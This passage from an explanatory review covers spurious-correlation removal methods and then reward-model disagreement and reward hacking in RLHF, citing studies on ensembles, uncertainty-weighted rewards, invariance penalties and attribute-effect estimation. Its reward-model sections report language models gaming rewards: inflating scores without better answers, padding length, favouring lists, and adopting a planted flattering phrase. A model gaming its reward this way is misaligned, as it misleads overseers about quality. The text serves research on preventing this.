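for each pair x and x′. If a cow on grass has the features (1, 1) for outline and ground, and the same cow on a beach has (1, −1), the difference is (0, 2). The constraint then forces the weight on the ground to be 0. A perfect pair can thus remove one spurious direction, and in a simulation with 20 such directions, 20 perfect pairs were enough.

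Real pairs also differ by accident, so with enough pairs, strict constraints would remove useful features too. Bai and colleagues find the r directions in which the pairs differ most and constrain only those. For linear models, they prove that the loss on new data is at most the loss on familiar data plus a term for the spurious directions that the constraint missed. A larger r reduces the second term but leaves the classifier fewer directions to use.

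The method was tested on features from CLIP, a pretrained image model. In ColoredMNIST, a digit's color predicts the label in training but usually indicates the wrong label in testing, and shape alone allows at most 75% accuracy. The ordinary classifier scored 85.2% on familiar data and 9.3% after the reversal, while the matched classifier scored 74.0% and 69.3%. This is a structural failure, because ignoring color lowers accuracy on familiar data, here by about 11 points. On images of birds against land or water backgrounds, matching raised worst-group accuracy only from 78.1% to 81.2%, and using random pairs reduced it to 26.9%, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the pairs.

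### A penalty for continuous features

The MMD penalties compare groups, which is awkward if Z is continuous, such as age. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2024) uses another kernel-based penalty, HSCIC, which measures whether predictions still depend on chosen variables once other variables are known. It can handle continuous features and several features at once.

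Quinzan and colleagues also prove that a penalty of exactly zero guarantees invariance. This is compatible with Fawkes and Evans's result because the definition of invariance is different. Quinzan and colleagues require the distribution of predictions to stay the same among cases with the same recorded features, but not the prediction for each individual case. They also assume that the causal graph is known and that the recorded data determine certain unrecorded influences.

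The method did about as well as the MMD penalties on the text problems of Veitch and colleagues. In simulations, stronger penalties made predictions more invariant and less accurate. Quinzan and colleagues point out that the penalty can favor a less accurate predictor, not just choose between equally good ones, so the loss of accuracy may remain even with more data. They suggest training an ordinary model first, deciding how much accuracy to give up, and then searching for the strongest penalty within that limit. The penalty is slow to compute, and *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes a related one that needs a third as many regressions.

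### Learning from several sources

Invariant risk minimisation needs neither pairs nor a record of Z. It uses training data from several environments, sources in which the spurious association differs in strength, and minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ(dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²].

Rₑ is the loss in environment e, and w multiplies all of the model's scores. The derivative is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

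Suppose a shortcut is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A model that relies on it and assigns 80% confidence to its predictions is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. With a feature that is right 80% of the time in both environments, the same confidence would match the model's accuracy.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this on three text datasets, with shortcuts that arose from confounding, from selection, or from the label itself. They then reversed the shortcut. Three of the nine combinations show the pattern:

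| Task and source of the shortcut | Familiar data, ordinary training | Familiar data, invariant training | Reversed, ordinary training | Reversed, invariant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful book reviews, confounding | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| News topics, selection | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Film genres, label | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |

Across all nine, invariant training lowered performance by 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data and raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points after the reversal. The conditions favored invariant training because Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments to expose the shortcut. They cite earlier work that found little benefit when MNLI's natural genres served as environments.

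They also tested a real association between gender and profession in short biographies, after adjusting its strength. Average accuracy after the reversal rose from 43% to 79% across ten pairs of professions. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, whose biographies are harder to tell apart without gender.

The classifier's reliance on actor names was harder to reduce without losing accuracy. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. After ordinary training, a misleading name cut accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4%. With a strong penalty, it cut accuracy only from 71.6% to 67.1%, but the penalty also lowered accuracy on reviews without an inserted name by more than four points. In all of these experiments, the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model.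 A fully fine-tuned model can adjust more parameters, so it might satisfy the penalty while still using the irrelevant feature.

### When finding the right features takes too long

Even if the data identify the features to keep, an algorithm may not be able to find them in a reasonable time. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for certain artificial problems, assuming that a related search problem is hard. In each problem, one combination of features predicts the label in the same way in every environment. An exhaustive search can find this combination using a number of examples that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. But an algorithm that found it in a running time that also grows only as a fixed power would solve the related search problem too, which the assumption rules out.

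Zhou and colleagues build such a problem from data in which a few unknown features, out of very many, jointly predict the label. They add one spurious feature whose link to the label differs between environments. The spurious feature is easy to spot, but finding the useful combination is as hard as before. The difficulty remains with only two environments, even if they differ substantially.

The assumption is unproved. It resembles a conjecture about finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows from that conjecture. The result also applies only to the worst case, so it does not imply that removing sentiment from a review classifier is hard.

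In simulations where four of 20 features were worth keeping, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. It had only 4,845 sets of four to check, whereas choosing 10 features from 100 would mean checking about 17 trillion sets.

Too little variation between environments is a separate problem that more computing cannot solve. If the spurious features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, it may be impossible to tell which features are stable, even with unlimited data. In one class of models, halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of examples needed, so a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones. Fast methods can succeed if the correlations between spurious features and the label visibly change between environments while the correlations between useful features and the label stay the same.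 Zhou and colleagues place ColoredMNIST and the bird photographs roughly in this easier group.

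## Reward models that agree on validation data and disagree in use

Developers want language models to give answers that people prefer, but they can't ask people to rate every answer, so they train a reward model to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This changes the answers it gives, so even a reward model with good validation accuracy soon has to score answers unlike those it was tested on.

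### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Its training data are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

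Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Validation accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead changes the language model's weights to maximise

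E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the language model in training and π₀ is the version it started from. The KL divergence between them grows as π moves away from π₀, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalises that divergence.

### A harmless ambiguity and a harmful one

Suppose three reward models score three answers to one prompt, and only the first two answers appear in the training data:

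| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Rejected answer | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Probability of the recorded preference | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| New answer, written as a list | 0 | 3 | 4 |

If reward model B scores every answer 3 points higher than reward model A, the two models fit the training data equally well, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The same holds if B adds a different constant C(x) for each prompt x. This ambiguity is harmless in both uses, because the constant doesn't change which answer scores highest, and it adds the same amount to the expected reward whatever the language model writes.

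Model C fits the training pair as well as A and B do, but it gives the list the highest score. Best-of-3 selection would return the list under model C and the preferred answer under A or B. The scores from A and C differ by more than a constant, so the difference affects what users receive.

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores changes none of its comparisons, but it can change which answer wins when developers combine several models. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 1. If we take the lower score for each answer, we get 0 and 1, so the second answer wins. If we first add 10 to both of the second model's scores, the lower scores are 3 and 1, so the first answer wins. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂), which pulls the two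 scores in each training pair towards opposite sides of zero.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from an assistant. The third task was to score whether a news article supports its summary. It used labels for single examples instead of pairs, so its scores can't be shifted by an arbitrary constant, as scores learned from pairs can.

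The table gives mean validation accuracy and the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Size | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (220 million weights) | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| Large (770 million) | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| XL (3 billion) | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The models agreed much less when used to pick the best of 16 answers. Two large models from different pretraining runs chose the same Reddit summary only 39% of the time, compared with 65% for two that shared a run. For assistant replies, the figures were 41% and 58%. Random choices would match 6% of the time. At all three sizes, models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time on both tasks. As with BERT's gender stereotypes, the pretraining seed has an effect that fine-tuning doesn't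 remove.

The scores suggest that the models' different choices among the 16 answers aren't just harmless picks between equally good ones. When a large model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.79 to 2.91. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.74, and models with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.35. About 8% of the apparent gain therefore disappeared in the first case and 26% in the second.

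The 26% share was already 24% when the models chose between only two summaries. We would expect a roughly constant share if each score combines a part common to all the models with an error of its own, since picking the highest score also picks favourable errors. Most of the gain survived the change of model, so best-of-n selection was not just exploiting one model's mistakes.

### Why optimisation moves answers away from the training data

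RLHF can change the answers much more than best-of-n selection. In theory, the language model that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ).

Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's outputs, and the reward model wrongly scores it one point above all the others. With λ = 0.3, its share rises to about 0.3% in the optimised model. With λ = 0.1, it rises to 69%, even though a validation set of a few thousand answers might contain no example of the error. Best-of-n selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, so even with n = 64 the share would stay below 1%.

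Real training only approximates this optimum, but Eisenstein and colleagues observed the expected loss of agreement. Every 2,000 steps of RLHF on Reddit summaries, they sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, and it fell further when λ was small. It was also lower between reward models from different pretraining runs. Some of the fall may have occurred because the five summaries became more alike, which would make it easier for small errors to change their order.

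### What an ensemble corrects

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five models at a time by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last two rules are conservative, because an answer does well only if nearly every model gives it a good score.

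They then compared the chosen answers with ordinary answers from the starting language model. The evaluator was a larger T5 reward model, which was 79.5% accurate on Reddit summaries. This table shows how often it scored the chosen answer higher, using the mean for the ensembles:

| Task and size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
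| Reddit summaries, large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

(The summaries are the best of 64 and the replies the best of 32.)

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, which is consistent with the larger disagreements between models from different pretrainings. The choice of rule for combining the models' scores mattered less. With five XL models from different pretrainings, the four rules scored between 88.3% and 90.0% on summaries, and the mean did best. The conservative rules had a slight advantage only with smaller models.

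The benefit was larger in RLHF, where a weak penalty can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model earns higher scores without giving better answers. With single base-size models on assistant replies, reducing the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's average score from 1.43 to −0.35. With ensembles from different pretrainings, the score fell only from 1.51 to 1.22.

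The evaluator had the same training data as the smaller reward models, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for XL models with the language model PaLM 2 as the evaluator, because it had not been trained on those preferences. Ensembles still beat single models. The pretraining ensemble was still the best at selecting Reddit summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly at selecting assistant replies. They also found more reward hacking with PaLM 2 than with the T5 evaluator, so an evaluator trained on the same preferences can make optimisation look more successful than it is.

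### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the language models' answers that ensembles did not prevent:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About half of them were lists after RLHF with the ensemble, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage they had in common with the original post also doubled.
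- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those summaries also contained fewer numbers, probably because a vague summary has fewer details to get wrong.

Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models doesn't stop a language model from padding its answers if every reward model favors length. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. Even the minimum rises by 0.8 points per sentence, so the language model keeps adding sentences. If the five values were −1.0, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.0, the minimum would fall with every sentence, which would discourage long answers, although the mean would not change with length.

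Disagreement can therefore reveal features whose effect on the score depends on the seed, but not features that every model rewards, whether because the training data favour them or because the models share a bias towards them. The training data may explain a shared reward for length, since people preferred slightly longer summaries and RLHF greatly exaggerated the preference. A reward for lists is harder to explain this way because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' networks all learned the same simple feature, so averaging ten of them didn't help.

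Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty far from their training data. RLHF can produce answers unlike that data, on which all the models err in the same direction, so close agreement on such answers is poor evidence that a score is right.

### Ten sets of scores from one Gemma model

A large spread in raw scores can overstate how much reward models disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) built ten reward models on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using about 50,000 preference pairs. The ten models gave clearly different scores to the same factual answer about who created Superman. Some of this spread could come from a constant added to all of a model's scores for a prompt, which doesn't change how the model ranks answers. They therefore also compared the difference between each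 model's scores for a preferred and a rejected answer, which cancels the constant.

Their figures appear in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024). The table gives the average variance across the ten models, for scores on a scale from 1 to 20.

| Test set | Score of the preferred answer | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
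| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The second column is much smaller than the first, whereas it would be about twice as large if the models' errors on the two answers were unrelated and equally large. Most of the raw variance therefore comes from offsets that affect both answers. On reasoning, the standard deviation falls from about 2.2 points to 0.3. Even the remaining variance does not always change which answer is chosen, because a model that doubles every difference still ranks the answers the same way.

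The ten models were also less independent than models from ten full training runs. Banerjee and colleagues trained one complete reward model, froze its base, and then trained ten final layers of 2,048 weights each, so all ten models used the same internal features. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagree more when their pretraining differs, so this experiment probably understates how much complete retraining would change the relative scores.

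Banerjee and colleagues also use the variance in training, by giving the language model the reward

(r − c)/σ²,

where c is a weighted average score and σ² is the variance between reward models. Scores on which the models disagree then have less influence. In a later experiment with twenty final layers and Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, training on ordinary scores made the language model worse than its starting version in an estimated 64% of cases when it could move furthest from that version. With the adjusted reward, this fell to 5%. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the improvement was from 38% to 25%.

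These results have two limits. The evaluation used another reward model to measure whether the language model had improved, so an error it shared with the twenty would have counted as improvement. σ² is computed from raw scores, so the method can also reduce the influence of a prompt on which the models' scores differ only by a harmless constant.

### Penalising a reward model for using length or flattery

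If developers already know which feature should not matter, they can train for counterfactual invariance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add the MMD penalty from the review experiments to the Bradley-Terry loss. When that feature is length, they sort answers into length bins and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions. The unconditional version applies the penalty to all answers together, while the conditional version applies it separately to preferred and rejected answers.

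One experiment tested for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user, by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of one answer in each training pair. The phrase was in the preferred answer 80% of the time. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the measured rate of the phrase was 92.7%. The unconditional penalty reduced it to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%. The conditional penalty's advantage fits the theorem of Veitch and colleagues, because the label determined where the phrase went, as in anti-causal data.

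However, the user in these prompts always suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment tests reliance on a planted phrase and doesn't show whether the language model would stop agreeing with false claims. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the measure requires the phrase to appear in at least one of the 50 sampled answers or in all of them.

Wang and colleagues found that stronger penalties in their length experiments made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. Language models trained with the penalised rewards also did better against their starting version than models trained with an ordinary reward and a simple deduction for length. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful information, and an unconditional penalty can remove that legitimate difference in reward too.

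The conditional penalty could also reduce accuracy. In a test of sentiment classification on film reviews, where a concept (music, acting or comedy) was misleadingly associated with sentiment, it lowered average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept from 74% to 58%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised accuracy to at least 94%. No version was best in every test, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead divides a reward model's internal representation into two parts and trains one of them to carry no information about the reward.

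### Measuring the effect of one attribute

To check whether a reward model depends on an attribute such as length, we could compare its average scores for long and short answers. But long answers may also be more accurate or better organised. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead estimate the average effect of changing the attribute while everything else stays the same:

E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0))],

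where Y(1) is the answer with the attribute and Y(0) is the same answer without it. They use GPT-4o to rewrite each answer, but it makes other changes as well, such as correcting typing errors. They therefore rewrite the rewrite to restore the original attribute and compare the two rewritten versions.

One film review in the test, which began with a vowel and was full of typing errors, scored −7.6. A rewrite with clean spelling that began with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did a second clean rewrite that began with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 0, because both have clean spelling. When the researchers added more typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel, the simpler estimates became increasingly wrong, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed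 near zero.

The method gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length in leading reward models than a simple comparison of averages did. One of these models had been designed to reduce another's length bias, and its improvement was also smaller than it first appeared. These results don't contradict Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that summaries doubled in length, because they studied different reward models and RLHF can greatly amplify even a small preference.

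Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and have a separate, additive effect on the score. Both assumptions could fail for length if, for example, GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one. An average effect of zero is also weaker than counterfactual invariance, since a reward model could add a point for length on half the prompts and subtract one on the rest.

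### When the prompt should not matter

The harmless constant becomes a problem again when researchers compare rewards across prompts. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and labeled each pair by whether that difference should affect the answer. They found that Skywork, a widely available reward model, gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

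If the extra reward were the same for every answer, it would be another constant C(x) and would not affect standard reinforcement learning. But a reward model could also favour a warm tone for one group and a plain list for another, which would train the language model to answer the two groups differently. Demir and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

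Their remedy is to train the language model to earn equal average rewards on both prompts in a pair when the difference between the prompts should not matter. To remove the constant, they score both sets of answers under the same prompt, after changing words such as "she" to "he" where necessary. The training reduced the differences between groups while preserving overall quality. Equal average rewards don't guarantee equivalent answers, because the reward model could give the same score to detailed advice for one person and friendly but vague advice for another.
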